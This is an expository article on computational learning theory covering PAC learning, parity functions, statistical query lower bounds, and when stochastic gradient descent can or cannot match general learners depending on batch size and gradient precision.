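# What gradient descent can and cannot learn from limited samples

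## What does it take to learn from examples?

Computational learning theory studies what machines can learn from data, and how much data and computation they need to learn it. Most of it concerns supervised learning, in which a learner is an algorithm that receives examples, each an input with its label, and returns a rule for labeling new inputs. Spam filters and image classifiers are familiar cases. Gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks, is one such learner, and the theory lets us compare it with others by the same measures.

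Each example is a pair (x, y) of an input and its label, drawn independently from a probability distribution, called the data source, that the learner does not know. In the simplest case, a fixed function called the target determines every label. The learner knows that the target belongs to some target class, such as all functions that compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Some restriction of this kind is necessary because if the class contained every function, the training labels would carry no information about the labels of other inputs. At the opposite extreme, if there were only one possible data source, the problem would be trivial, because an algorithm could output the right answer without looking at any data (Misiakiewicz, 2025, *A Short Tutorial on the Computational Complexity of Deep Learning*).

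A loss function scores a single prediction. For yes-or-no labels the score is usually 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, and for numerical labels it is often the squared difference between the prediction and the label. The population loss of a rule is its expected loss on a new example from the data source, while the training loss is its average loss on the examples seen. The learner can compute only the training loss, and the two can differ greatly. For example, a lookup table that stores every training example and answers 0 to everything else has zero training loss, but on a large set of inputs with balanced labels it is wrong about half the time. Sometimes even the best available rule makes mistakes, because the labels contain noise or the class of rules being considered leaves out the true relationship. The fair measure is then the excess loss, which is the population loss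 of the learned model minus the lowest population loss of any available rule.

### The PAC standard

The standard definition of successful learning, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, comes from Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). An algorithm PAC-learns a class of rules if, for every target rule in the class and every choice of allowed error ε and failure probability δ, a large enough sample leads it, with probability at least 1 − δ, to a rule whose error on new examples is at most ε. Both allowances are necessary. The guarantee is only probable because an unlucky sample may repeat the same input over and over, and only approximate because even a representative sample will miss some rare inputs. The number of examples a learner needs to meet this standard is its sample complexity.

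*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (Reyzin, 2020) gives the efficient version of the definition. The sample size and running time must be at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the input length and the size of the target's description, and the guarantee must hold for every input distribution. This is called distribution-free learning. Distribution-specific learning has to succeed only for one known input distribution, such as uniformly random bits or Gaussian vectors. A distribution-free algorithm is therefore a stronger result than a distribution-specific one, but an impossibility proof is stronger if it applies to a specific distribution such as uniform bits, because it also rules out distribution-free learning. If the proof relies on a contrived distribution instead, learning on uniform bits may still be possible.

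A learner needs computing time as well as examples, and time is the more demanding requirement. Reading a million examples takes at least a million steps, but learning from them may take far longer. Misiakiewicz describes many problems in which the examples contain enough information to find the target, yet no known algorithm finds it in polynomial time.

The remaining requirement applies to learners that never see individual examples. In the statistical query model, the learner asks for the average of a chosen function over the data source and receives an answer accurate to within a stated tolerance. Its requirements are the number of queries and how small the tolerance must be. Averaging the function over roughly 1/τ² examples answers a query with tolerance τ, so an efficient query learner can be converted into an efficient learner from examples. The converse is false, as *Noise-Tolerant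 Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* cites parity functions, which an algorithm can learn efficiently from clean examples but not from statistical queries.

### How many examples are enough

The most obvious way to learn is to choose the model with the lowest training loss, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). When the class H is finite and contains the target, a short calculation gives the number of examples ERM needs.

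Call a function in H bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad function agrees with the label of a random example with probability below 1 − ε, so it agrees with all m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). H contains at most |H| bad functions, so the probability that any of them survives all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

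m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

With that many examples, every function that fits the training data perfectly has error at most ε, except with probability δ. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the size of the class, so at ε = 0.1, doubling the number of candidate functions requires about seven more examples. If no function in the class fits perfectly, the number needed grows roughly as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, because the learner can no longer just discard functions that make a mistake and must distinguish between functions with slightly different error rates.

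Counting functions does not work for infinite classes, such as all thresholds on a line, so theorists use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension instead. This is the largest number d for which functions in the class can produce all 2^d possible labellings of some set of d inputs. A threshold rule on the line labels inputs 1 to the left of some point and 0 to the right. Such rules can give a single input either label, but they can never label the left of two inputs 0 and the right one 1, so the class has VC dimension 1 although it contains infinitely many thresholds. With unlimited computing time, a class of yes-or-no functions is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The number of examples needed is then proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε, up to a factor of at most ln(1/ε).

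### Parities on 50 bits

Parity functions have been the field's test case for decades. The input is a string of bits, and the label is 1 if a hidden subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones and 0 if it contains an even number. Each subset defines a different parity, so with 50 bits there are 2^50 parities, or about 1.1 quadrillion.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the finite-class bound is (50 ln 2 + ln 100)/0.1 = (34.66 + 4.61)/0.1, or 393 examples. The VC dimension of the class is 50. It is at least 50 because parities can produce every labelling of the 50 inputs that contain a single 1. The label of the input with its 1 in position i depends only on whether position i belongs to the subset, so each labelling corresponds to a choice of subset. The VC dimension cannot be 51, because 51 inputs have 2^51 possible labellings and there are only 2^50 parities.

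A few hundred examples are enough for any learner that finds a parity consistent with them. But a computer that looked for one by testing a billion subsets a second would need up to 13 days for 50 bits and around 40 trillion years for 100. A faster method uses the fact that a parity is a linear function in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Let the unknown sᵢ equal 1 if position i belongs to the hidden subset and 0 if it does not. Each example then gives one linear equation in these unknowns, and Gaussian elimination solves the system by adding equations together to eliminate unknowns.

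Here is the whole procedure on four bits. Suppose the data source supplies these examples:

| Input | Label | Equation (modulo 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1101 | 0 | s₁ + s₂ + s₄ = 0 |
| 0111 | 0 | s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 0 |
| 1011 | 1 | s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 1 |
| 0101 | 1 | s₂ + s₄ = 1 |

Adding the top equation to the third cancels s₁ and s₄ and leaves s₂ + s₃ = 1. Adding this to the second equation cancels s₂ and s₃ and leaves s₄ = 1. The last equation then gives s₂ = 0, so s₃ = 1, and the top equation gives s₁ = 1. The hidden subset is positions 1, 3 and 4. Trying subsets one by one could have meant checking all 16. Elimination took a handful of additions, and for n bits the work grows only as about n³.

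Some examples add no information. If the source had also supplied the input 1010 with label 0, that example's equation would have been the sum of the first two. This is why a learner needs slightly more examples than unknowns. Each label carries at most one bit of information, as the survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) notes, so at least 50 examples are needed to identify one of 2^50 subsets. With exactly 50 uniformly random inputs, the equations determine the subset only about 29% of the time, but with 60 they almost always do. Two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a given wrong subset fits all 60 uniformly random examples with probability 2^(−60). There are fewer than 2^50 wrong subsets, so the chance that any of them fits is below 2^(−10), or less than 0.001.

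The bound of 393 is larger than 60 because it holds for every input distribution and allows for bad functions that are wrong only a tenth of the time, which are hard to catch. Suppose, for example, that position 7 is 0 in every input the source produces. No amount of data can then reveal whether position 7 belongs to the subset, but this doesn't matter because position 7 never affects a label. Elimination still returns some parity that fits all the examples, and with 393 examples that parity has error at most 0.1 with 99% probability. The figure of 60 applies only to a specific input distribution, but there it is enough to find the exact subset.

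Elimination has two weaknesses that matter when comparing it with other learners, and the more serious is its sensitivity to noise. If the label of the last example in the table were wrongly 0, the same steps would return positions 2 and 4, a parity that disagrees with the true one on half of all inputs. Examples with random label noise still contain enough information to identify the subset, but Reyzin reports that it is widely believed no efficient algorithm can use it. The best general method in the survey takes 2^(O(n/log n)) time, only slightly better than exhaustive search.

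Elimination's other weakness is memory, since it has to store about n² bits of equations. Ran Raz proved in *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (2016) that this is close to necessary. An algorithm that reads examples one at a time with fewer than n²/25 bits of memory needs at least 2^(n/25) examples. For 50-bit inputs that is only four examples, so the theorem has no practical effect. For 1,000-bit inputs, the algorithm needs either 40,000 bits of memory or about a trillion examples. This is a mild constraint for neural networks, since 1,250 ordinary 32-bit weights already hold 40,000 bits.

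### Why fitting a neural network is harder

Each unit in a neural network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to the result. The outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next, and training adjusts the weights. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) for a network means finding the weights with the lowest training loss. ERM reduces to linear algebra for parities, but no shortcut works in every case for networks.

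In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest proved in 1988 that fitting a training set can be computationally hard even for a very small network. Their network has n binary inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, and each unit outputs one of two values depending on whether its weighted sum passes a threshold. Deciding whether any weights reproduce all the labels in a given training set is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

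The proof disguises a known hard puzzle as a training set. In the puzzle one must divide a collection of items into two groups so that no subset on a given list falls wholly inside one group. Each item becomes an input with a single 1 and a negative label. Each listed subset becomes an input with ones at the positions of its members and a positive label, and the all-zero input is positive too. A hidden unit can be pictured as a plane that cuts some negative points off from the all-zero input, and the two hidden units thus sort the items into two groups. If one plane cut off every member of a listed subset, it would also cut off the positive point that stands for the subset itself, and the network would mislabel that point. Weights that fit the data therefore exist exactly when the puzzle has a solution. (Six further points block the other ways in which the output unit could combine the two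 planes.)

This is a narrow, worst-case result about training sets built to be difficult and a network whose size and shape the learner may not change. Blum and Rivest also found a variant in which changing the model removes the obstacle. If the output unit computes the exclusive-or of the hidden units, deciding whether the three-unit network fits the data is still NP-complete (for inputs that may take three values). But a single threshold unit that also receives the products of all pairs of inputs can fit any data that the network can, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. Modern networks usually have far more weights than they need to fit their training data, so the hardness of fitting data with the smallest possible network has little bearing on them.

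In *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) note that networks of polynomial size can represent every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. An efficient method that always found the lowest training loss on such networks could therefore learn all of these functions from a moderate number of examples. Standard cryptographic assumptions rule this out, because such a method could break encryption. Gradient descent is efficient, so under these assumptions it cannot always find the lowest training loss.

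Gradient descent may also have an advantage over empirical risk minimization (ERM). When a network has many more weights than examples, many settings of the weights reach zero training loss, and most of them predict badly on new inputs. ERM generally does not choose among them. Gradient descent reaches particular settings that depend on its starting point and path, and these may predict much better than the typical one. Abbe and colleagues see this as a reason to study gradient descent as a learning method in its own right.

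### What gradient descent does

Let w be the list of all p weights of a network and f_w(x) its output on input x. The gradient of the loss is a list of p numbers, one for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Gradient descent begins from weights that are usually random and repeatedly moves each one a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

new w = w − γ · g,

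where g is the gradient and γ is the step size. Take a single linear unit with three inputs, all weights at 0, and the loss ½(f_w(x) − y)². For this loss the gradient is (f_w(x) − y) times x. On the input (1, 0, 1) with label 1 the prediction is 0, so the gradient is (−1, 0, −1), and with a step size of 0.1 the weights become (0.1, 0, 0.1). The prediction for that input rises from 0 to 0.2. In networks with many layers an algorithm called backpropagation computes the same quantity by working backwards from the output.

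The variants of the method differ in which examples they use to compute g. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step uses the average gradient over a mini-batch of b examples, where b may be as small as one. One-pass SGD uses each example only once. Multi-pass SGD stores a training set of m examples and reuses them, drawing a new mini-batch at each step. Full-batch gradient descent uses the whole training set at every step.

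| Method | Examples behind each step | Distinct examples used in T steps |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass SGD | b new ones | T × b |
| Multi-pass SGD | b drawn from the stored m | at most m |
| Full-batch gradient descent | all m | m |

Sample complexity counts the distinct examples an algorithm uses, however many steps it takes. Ten thousand steps with mini-batches of 100 use a million examples in one pass. Multi-pass SGD can take the same ten thousand steps with 50,000 examples by using each about 20 times. Reusing examples saves data but changes what the algorithm minimises. The gradient on a new example equals, on average, the gradient of the population loss, so one-pass SGD descends the population loss, with random errors. Full-batch gradient descent reduces the training loss, which doesn't guarantee that the population loss also falls.

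Gradient precision also has a large effect on what gradient descent can learn. Computers store gradients with limited accuracy, and the gradient precision ρ is the size of the rounding error allowed in each entry. Abbe and colleagues model it by clipping every example's gradient entries to the range from −1 to 1, averaging over the batch, and rounding each entry to a nearby multiple of ρ. In a batch of 1,000, a single example contributes at most 0.001 to any entry of the average. If the computer rounds to multiples of 1/256, or about 0.004, that contribution can be lost, leaving the algorithm with little information beyond the behaviour of the batch as a whole. Much finer rounding preserves information about each example.

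Elimination can use such traces because it treats every example as an exact equation. It finds the right parity on 50 bits from 60 examples in about 150,000 elementary operations. The examples contain all the information that ordinary gradient methods would need, but *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) cites experimental evidence that these methods fail on parities once the number of bits is even moderately large. On other targets they do very well. When does gradient descent match the best learner given the same examples?

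## What can be learned from averages alone?

Averaging gradients over a batch removes most of the detail of any single example. The statistical query (SQ) model gives a precise way to ask what a learner could achieve with unlimited computing time but only averages over the data source. Kearns devised it in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning from Statistical Queries* (1998), originally to cope with wrong labels.

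### Wrong labels

Suppose each training label is flipped independently with probability η < ½, called the noise rate. The learner must still find a rule with small error on the true labels. Its running time may grow at most polynomially in 1/(1 − 2η) as η approaches ½, where the labels become coin flips.

Many natural algorithms fail this test. Suppose each input has 50 bits and the target is a conjunction, which gives the label 1 exactly when every bit in a hidden set of positions is 1. If all the labels are correct, a learner can start with all 50 positions and remove any position that holds a 0 in an example labelled 1, and it will never remove a hidden position. But if one input with 25 zeros is wrongly labelled 1, the learner removes 25 positions at once, probably including some hidden ones.

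Kearns's remedy, in simplified form, is to estimate for each position the probability that it holds a 0 while the label is 1. For a hidden position this probability is exactly 0. The learner drops every position whose estimate exceeds τ. If every estimate is accurate to within τ, the learner keeps all the hidden positions, and any other position it keeps has a true probability of at most 2τ. The resulting conjunction is wrong only when the label is 1 and some kept position holds a 0, so its error is at most 50 × 2τ. With τ = 0.001, fifty estimates give an error of at most 0.1.

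Each of these estimates is a statistical query with tolerance τ. A query may average any function q(x, y) with values between −1 and 1. An oracle, whose workings the learner cannot see, may return any number within τ of the true average, including the least helpful one. A class is efficiently SQ-learnable if, for every target, input distribution and error ε, a learner reaches error at most ε with polynomially many queries whose tolerances are not too small (1/τ must also be polynomial). The definition has no failure probability δ because the oracle's answers are always within the tolerance.

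Kearns proved that every efficiently SQ-learnable class is also efficiently learnable from noisy examples. The proof shows how to correct an average for the noise. For a given query q, the noise has no effect on inputs where q has the same value for either label. On the other inputs, flipping the label changes q, so the noise shrinks the label's contribution to the average by a factor of 1 − 2η, where η is the probability that a label is flipped. The learner can reverse this shrinkage.

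For example, suppose the learner wants the probability that bit 1 and the label are both 1. If half of all inputs have bit 1 equal to 1, and 80% of those have the true label 1, the right answer is 0.4. If noise flips 10% of labels, only 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of those inputs are labeled 1, and the learner measures 0.37. It can estimate from the inputs alone that bit 1 is 1 half the time, so it computes (0.37 − 0.1 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.4. The division also magnifies sampling errors, so at noise rate η the learner needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples, which is 1.6 times as many at 10% noise and 25 times as many at 40%. A learner that doesn't know η can try a grid of values and keep the rule that agrees best with the noisy examples.

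Kearns found that almost every class then known to be efficiently PAC-learnable was also SQ-learnable, though some required a redesigned algorithm. The notable exception was parities.

### The price of a query in examples

A learner with ordinary examples can play the oracle itself by averaging q over a sample. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, shows that 2 ln(2q/δ)/τ² examples are enough to answer q queries within τ, all at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Boix-Adserà, in *Average-case statistical query algorithms*, gives the same rule without the constants, as log(q/δ)/τ². For δ = 0.01 the formula gives these sample sizes:

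| Number of queries | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.01 | τ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,060 | 106,000 | 10.6 million |
| 1,000 | 2,440 | 244,000 | 24.4 million |
| 1 million | 3,820 | 382,000 | 38.2 million |

A thousand times more queries cost little, while ten times more accuracy costs a hundred times as many examples.

The learner can use one sample for all its queries in this way if it chooses them in advance. Often, though, later queries depend on earlier answers. The learner can then draw a fresh sample for each round, which multiplies the number of examples needed by the number of rounds. Alternatively, Kearns showed that a single sample still works if q in the formula counts every query the learner might make, not just those it does make.

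### A gradient is a bundle of queries

While the weights stay fixed, each entry of the gradient is a function of a single example. Its average over a batch estimates its expected value, which is what a statistical query returns. One step on a network with p weights therefore amounts to p queries, and T steps to p × T, which is how Boix-Adserà counts them. Training a million weights for 10,000 steps takes 10 billion queries. If the entries lie between −1 and 1, the average of each over a batch of 10,000 examples has a typical error of at most 0.01.

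*On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Song, Vempala and colleagues, 2017) uses this correspondence to apply statistical-query lower bounds to network training, regardless of architecture, loss function or variant of gradient descent. Where the correspondence holds, gradient descent cannot learn anything that statistical queries cannot. It has limits because very small batches and very precise gradients can reveal individual examples, and the next section gives the exact conditions.

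### Why averages hide a parity

Let the inputs be 50 uniformly random bits, and write the label as +1 if the hidden subset S contains an even number of ones and −1 if it contains an odd number. Call this label χ_S(x). Any query splits into a part that ignores the label and a part that multiplies it:

q(x, y) = a(x) + y · b(x),

where a(x) is the average of q(x, 1) and q(x, −1), and b(x) is half their difference. Bshouty and Feldman (2002), in *On Using Extended Statistical Queries to Avoid Membership Queries*, introduced this kind of decomposition. The exact answer to the query is then

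E[a(x)] + E[b(x) χ_S(x)].

The first term is the same for every subset S, so the learner can find out about the hidden subset only from the second term, the correlation between b and the hidden parity.

Few parities can have a large correlation with the same b. Two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the product of the two averages to 0, while the square of each is always 1. The parities thus behave like perpendicular axes of length 1. There are as many of them as there are inputs, so every function b is a weighted sum of parities, and the weight on χ_T is the correlation c_T = E[b(x) χ_T(x)]. If we square this sum and average over the inputs, the products of different parities vanish, which leaves Parseval's identity:

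the sum of c_T² over all subsets T = E[b(x)²] ≤ 1.

The squares of the correlations add up to at most 1, so at most 1/τ² correlations can be larger than τ in size. This means at most 1/τ² parities can shift the answer to a query by more than τ.

With τ = 0.01, E[a(x)] is a valid answer to a query for all but at most 10,000 of the roughly 1.1 × 10^15 parities. If the oracle always returns it, each query rules out at most 10,000 candidates, so narrowing them down to one takes about 10^11 queries. After half that many, at least half of the parities still fit every answer. The learner cannot choose one rule that works for several of them, because a rule with error below ¼ on one parity has error above ¼ on every other. Choosing queries based on earlier answers doesn't help either, because the learner could have computed E[a(x)] without any labels.

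Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the general count as roughly 2^n τ² queries for n bits, which exceeds 10^26 for 100 bits at the same tolerance. The proof holds however much computing time the learner has, and it relies on no unproven assumption. Yet Gaussian elimination solves the 50-bit problem from 60 noise-free examples, so SQ learning is strictly weaker than PAC learning.

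The simplest strategy with queries is to test each subset T in turn by requesting the average of y · χ_T(x), which is 1 if T is the hidden subset and 0 otherwise. A tolerance of 0.4 is enough to distinguish these values. At that tolerance, a query can rule out at most six parities, so no strategy can reduce the number of queries by more than a factor of about six compared with testing every subset.

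Kearns's proof shows that when the hidden parity on n bits is random, the answer to a yes-or-no query has variance at most 1/2^(n+2). For 50 bits, the answer typically moves by no more than 0.000000015, and detecting a shift that small would take a sample several times larger than the number of distinct inputs.

The information is missing because each query looks at one example at a time, while elimination combines examples. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* also considers queries about groups of examples. With groups of 50, a learner can ask for the probability that 50 random examples determine the subset and that elimination then puts position i in it. The answer is 0 if position i isn't in the subset and 0.29 if it is, since 50 random examples determine the subset with probability 0.29. Fifty such queries with tolerance 0.1, one for each position,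 identify the parity. Small groups don't help in the same way. The paper proves that if a learner can predict a class slightly better than chance with queries about O(log n) examples, it can also predict that class better than chance with ordinary queries.

### SQ dimension

The parity argument needs only a large collection of functions with almost no correlation between them. *Weakly Learning DNF and Characterizing Statistical Query Learning Using Fourier Analysis* (Blum, Furst and colleagues, 1994) turned this into a general measure, the SQ dimension. For a given input distribution, the SQ dimension of a class is the largest number d such that the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d in absolute value.

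Reyzin gives a lower bound of (dτ² − 1)/2 queries for reaching a correlation of τ with the target when tolerances are at least τ. A learner can also measure the target's correlation with each of the d functions. At least one correlation must be larger than about 1/d, because otherwise the target could be added to the collection, which is already as large as possible. So a learner can efficiently do slightly better than guessing, which theorists call weak learning, when d is polynomial but not when d grows faster than any polynomial.

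The SQ dimension of the parities on n bits is 2^n, while their VC dimension, which governs the number of examples needed, is only n. Other classes are also difficult because they contain parities. A decision tree that checks 10 bits has 1,023 question nodes and can compute the parity of those bits. With 1,000 input bits, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 ways to choose the 10, so trees of this modest size can compute at least that many uncorrelated functions.

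Weak learning, which only requires doing somewhat better than chance, can be much easier than learning accurately. One example is the class of functions that equal 1 when the first bit is 1 and otherwise equal a hidden parity. A learner that always predicts 1 is right about 75% of the time without any queries, but doing appreciably better requires learning the parity, which takes exponentially many queries. Reyzin's survey uses this class to show that the SQ dimension for a fixed distribution can be as low as 1 even when accurate learning is infeasible. This gap cannot arise if the learner can do better than chance on every input distribution, because boosting can then combine many weak rules, each trained on a reweighted version of the data, into an accurate one.

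The result also holds when the oracle's errors are random, like sampling errors, rather than chosen to be unhelpful. Reyzin cites a theorem about an oracle that draws a fresh sample for each query and returns the sample's actual average. The total number of examples drawn must still be at least proportional to the SQ dimension, which means on the order of 10^15 examples for 50-bit parities.

Smooth functions can be as hard to learn as functions of bits. Song and colleagues constructed targets that add up a hidden subset of n real-valued inputs and pass the sum through a nearly periodic wave. A network with one hidden layer and roughly √n units can compute such a target exactly. But if the inputs are Gaussian and each query is about as accurate as an average over a polynomial number of examples, a learner needs exponentially many queries in n to beat a constant prediction by a useful margin.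 When two targets use different subsets, the inputs that only one of them includes shift its wave by many periods, so the average barely depends on which subset is correct. In the experiments, training failed abruptly once the wave became fast enough relative to the number of inputs, and the network did no better than a constant prediction.

### Parity with noise

Since every SQ-learnable class is learnable from noisy labels, one might hope that the converse holds as well. Parity with noise is the obvious place to look for a counterexample. Elimination fails there because adding equations compounds the errors in their labels. The sum of s labels with noise rate η is correct with probability

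½ + ½(1 − 2η)^s.

At 10% noise, a sum of 4 labels is right about 70% of the time, but a sum of 25 is right only 50.2% of the time. Elimination on 50 bits routinely produces sums of about 25 labels.

Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman found a way to keep the sums short, which they describe in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*. The method uses far more examples than elimination needs. Take 50 bits and cut every input into five blocks of 10. The procedure then has four steps:

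1. Draw 5,120 examples and sort them into groups that share the same last block. There are at most 2^10 = 1,024 groups.
2. In each group, add one example to all the others and discard it. The last block of every remaining example is now zero.
3. Repeat for the next three blocks. At least 1,024 examples remain, each the sum of 16 originals and nonzero only in its first block.
4. Look for the input 1000…0. It turns up about 63% of the time, and its label is a vote on whether position 1 belongs to the hidden subset.

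This method clears ten bits per round of additions, compared with one for elimination. At 10% noise, each vote is correct with probability 51.4%, and a majority of about 17,000 votes is correct 99.9% of the time. Collecting these votes takes roughly 140 million examples, which the learner can reuse for the other positions by shifting the bits. In total, the method uses about 30 billion additions, compared with 10^15 candidate subsets.

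With the best block length, the algorithm runs in the 2^(O(n/log n)) time mentioned earlier for n bits. It needs just as many examples, and the paper left open whether a polynomial number would be enough at a comparable speed. The small gain over exhaustive search was enough to separate learning from noisy examples from learning from statistical queries. The algorithm runs in polynomial time on parities that involve only the first k bits of the input, with k proportional to log n · log log n. But this class contains n^(O(log log n)) uncorrelated functions, more than any polynomial, so no efficient SQ learner exists. It was the first class proved to be efficiently learnable from noisy examples but not from statistical queries. The paper itself calls the separation "rather small", and Reyzin calls the class artificial.

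Researchers still rely on the belief that no efficient algorithm learns noisy parities on all n bits. For example, *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) uses it to prove a hardness theorem. The problem is easier when the parity depends on only a small number k of the bits, because a learner can try all subsets of size k in about n^k steps. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), the best known algorithm takes n^(ck) steps for a constant c below 1, and no known algorithm has an exponent that grows more slowly than k.

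### Queries that only correlate

Many results about gradient descent use a narrower kind of query. In a correlational statistical query (CSQ), the learner chooses a function φ of the input alone and receives an estimate of E[φ(x) y], the average of φ(x) times the label. It cannot make queries that leave out the label or use it in any other way.

Training with squared loss makes queries of this kind. For the loss ½(f_w(x) − y)², the gradient entry for weight j is

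f_w(x) · ∂f_w(x)/∂w_j − y · ∂f_w(x)/∂w_j.

The first term does not depend on the label, and the average of the second is a correlational query. A learner that knows the input distribution can compute the average of the first term on its own, so all its information about the target comes from correlations.

When labels take only two values and the input distribution is known, CSQ and SQ learning are equivalent up to small changes in tolerance. Every statistical query can be written as q = a + y · b, where a and b depend only on the input, so its average is the sum of a label-free average, which the learner can compute, and one correlation. The parity bound therefore applies to both.

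The equivalence breaks down if the input distribution is unknown. The standard SQ model doesn't give the learner this distribution (Patel, 2026, *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity*). An SQ learner can study it through queries that ignore the label, but a CSQ learner cannot. Suppose φ has a correlation of 0.05 with the label. It may match the label perfectly on 5% of the inputs and be zero elsewhere, or it may match the label weakly on all of them. A learner that knows nothing about the inputs cannot tell which. Reyzin cites a proof by Vitaly Feldman that half-spaces, which label inputs by which side of a plane they lie on, are SQ-learnable for every input distribution but not CSQ-learnable.

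CSQ can also be weaker if the labels take more than two values, even when the distribution is known. Joshi, Misiakiewicz and Srebro (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning Sparse Functions with Statistical and Gradient Queries*, give an example with d inputs that are each +1 or −1. Four of them, in unknown positions, determine the label:

y = x₁x₂x₃ + x₁x₂x₄ + x₁x₃x₄ + x₂x₃x₄.

The label is uncorrelated with every single input and every product of two inputs. It correlates only with the four products of three relevant inputs, and a CSQ learner needs on the order of d³ queries to find them. An SQ learner can instead use the fact that the label equals 4 only when all four relevant inputs are +1, which happens one time in sixteen. For each position, it requests the average over all examples of a value that equals the input when y = 4 and 0 otherwise. This average is 1/16 for a relevant position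 and 0 for any other. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 queries with tolerance 0.03 are enough, compared with about 166 million possible triples.

The absolute loss |f_w(x) − y| gives gradient queries the same advantage, because its slope depends only on whether the prediction is above or below the label. If the network currently predicts 3 for every input, the slope is −1 where the label is 4 and +1 everywhere else, so it distinguishes the informative examples from the rest. Joshi and colleagues proved that for any target that depends on a few inputs, gradient queries with the absolute loss are as powerful as general statistical queries, while with squared loss they are only as powerful as correlational ones.

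## Can gradient descent imitate any learning algorithm?

A statistical query returns an average over the whole data source, which hides the details of single examples. SGD with a batch size of one does no averaging, so each update depends on the details of one example. A suitable network might use those details the way Gaussian elimination does. Whether this works depends on the batch size, the gradient precision and the initial weights.

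### Training on one example at a time

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that for any learning problem that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, there is a polynomial-size network that SGD can train to almost the same accuracy in polynomially many steps, using one example per step. The network's starting weights depend on the algorithm it imitates, but not on the target function.

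The network has a fixed circuit, which carries out a step of the algorithm, and a memory, which stores each bit as the sign of a weight. The circuit's units have an activation function that is flat for inputs above 1.5 or below −1.5, and the starting weights keep every unit of the circuit in these flat regions. The gradient for the circuit's weights is therefore zero, so training never changes them. To flip a bit, the circuit opens a path from the bit's weight to the network's output. The step size is so large that one update then moves the weight to exactly the opposite value.

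If the network's output equals the label, the gradient of the loss is zero and no bit can flip. To avoid this, the circuit deliberately makes the output wrong half the time. It takes a random bit r from an extra input, prepares the memory update that would be right if the label were r, and outputs the opposite of r. If the label is r, the output is wrong and the update goes through. Otherwise the example changes nothing, so the network needs about twice as many examples as the original algorithm.

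For parities on n bits, the memory holds up to n examples. When a new input arrives, the circuit checks whether it is the sum, modulo 2, of some stored inputs. If it is, the circuit outputs the sum of their labels, modulo 2. If it isn't, the circuit tries to store the new example. For 50 bits, this takes 2,550 bits of memory, a 6-bit counter and about 100 examples.

The activation function in the proof cubes small inputs, which forces the network to have at least 10^79 memory units, no matter how small the problem is. Abbe and Sandon call this "impractically large" and note that a gentler activation function would reduce the minimum to around 1,000.

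They also proved that averaging removes this ability. Suppose each step uses the average gradient over the whole data source plus random noise with a variance of only 2^(−n/10). For large n, a network of polynomial size trained on parities for fewer than 2^(n/10) steps then stays within 2^(−n/10) of chance accuracy, unless the step size or the gradients are exponentially large. The noise matters because the hidden subset changes the average gradient by even less. Noise of that size in the labels would do no harm, because elimination could round it away. The general version of this bound weakens as the batch shrinks and rules out nothing at a batch size of one.

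### Batch size and precision

Few people train with batches of one. Abbe and colleagues worked out how far the result extends to larger batches, using the clipped and rounded gradients described earlier. Without clipping, one could multiply every gradient by a million to make the error from rounding to multiples of 1/256 negligible.

A value within ρ/4 of a multiple of ρ rounds to that multiple. Any other value may round to either neighboring multiple, and a learner must succeed however these values are rounded. This rule models the uncertain last digit of real computer arithmetic. It also prevents a network from using rounding to detect tiny signals. If the computer always rounded to the nearest multiple, a network could hold a value exactly at the midpoint between two multiples, where even a tiny signal would change the rounded result.

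With b for the batch size, the main results are these:

- With any batch size, SGD can imitate every SQ learner. Queries with tolerance τ require ρ = τ/16. If one batch is too small to answer a query accurately, the network repeats the query over several batches and averages the answers.
- If bρ < 1/8, SGD can imitate every learner that works from examples.
- If bρ² is larger than a constant times log(Tp/δ), where T is the number of steps, p the number of weights and δ a small allowance for extra error, SGD can do no more than an SQ learner that makes T × p queries with tolerance ρ/8.

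For networks and training runs of polynomial size, the last condition holds whenever b grows faster than log(n)/ρ². The reverse of the second result always holds, because a learner that has examples can compute the gradients itself.

When n = 1,000 and ρ = 1/256, batches smaller than 32 give SGD the full power of learning from examples. Batches far larger than ln(1,000) × 256², or about 450,000, leave it with only the power of statistical queries. The constants in the proof require batches of about 240 million for a network with a million weights, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.01.

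The thresholds change quickly with precision. The table measures precision as the gap between neighbouring numbers just below 1 in three common number formats. This matches the model only roughly, because the gaps in these formats are smaller near zero.

| Format | ρ | Full power for batches below | Only SQ power for batches far above |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 1/256 | 32 | 450,000 |
| 16-bit floating point | 1/2,048 | 256 | 29 million |
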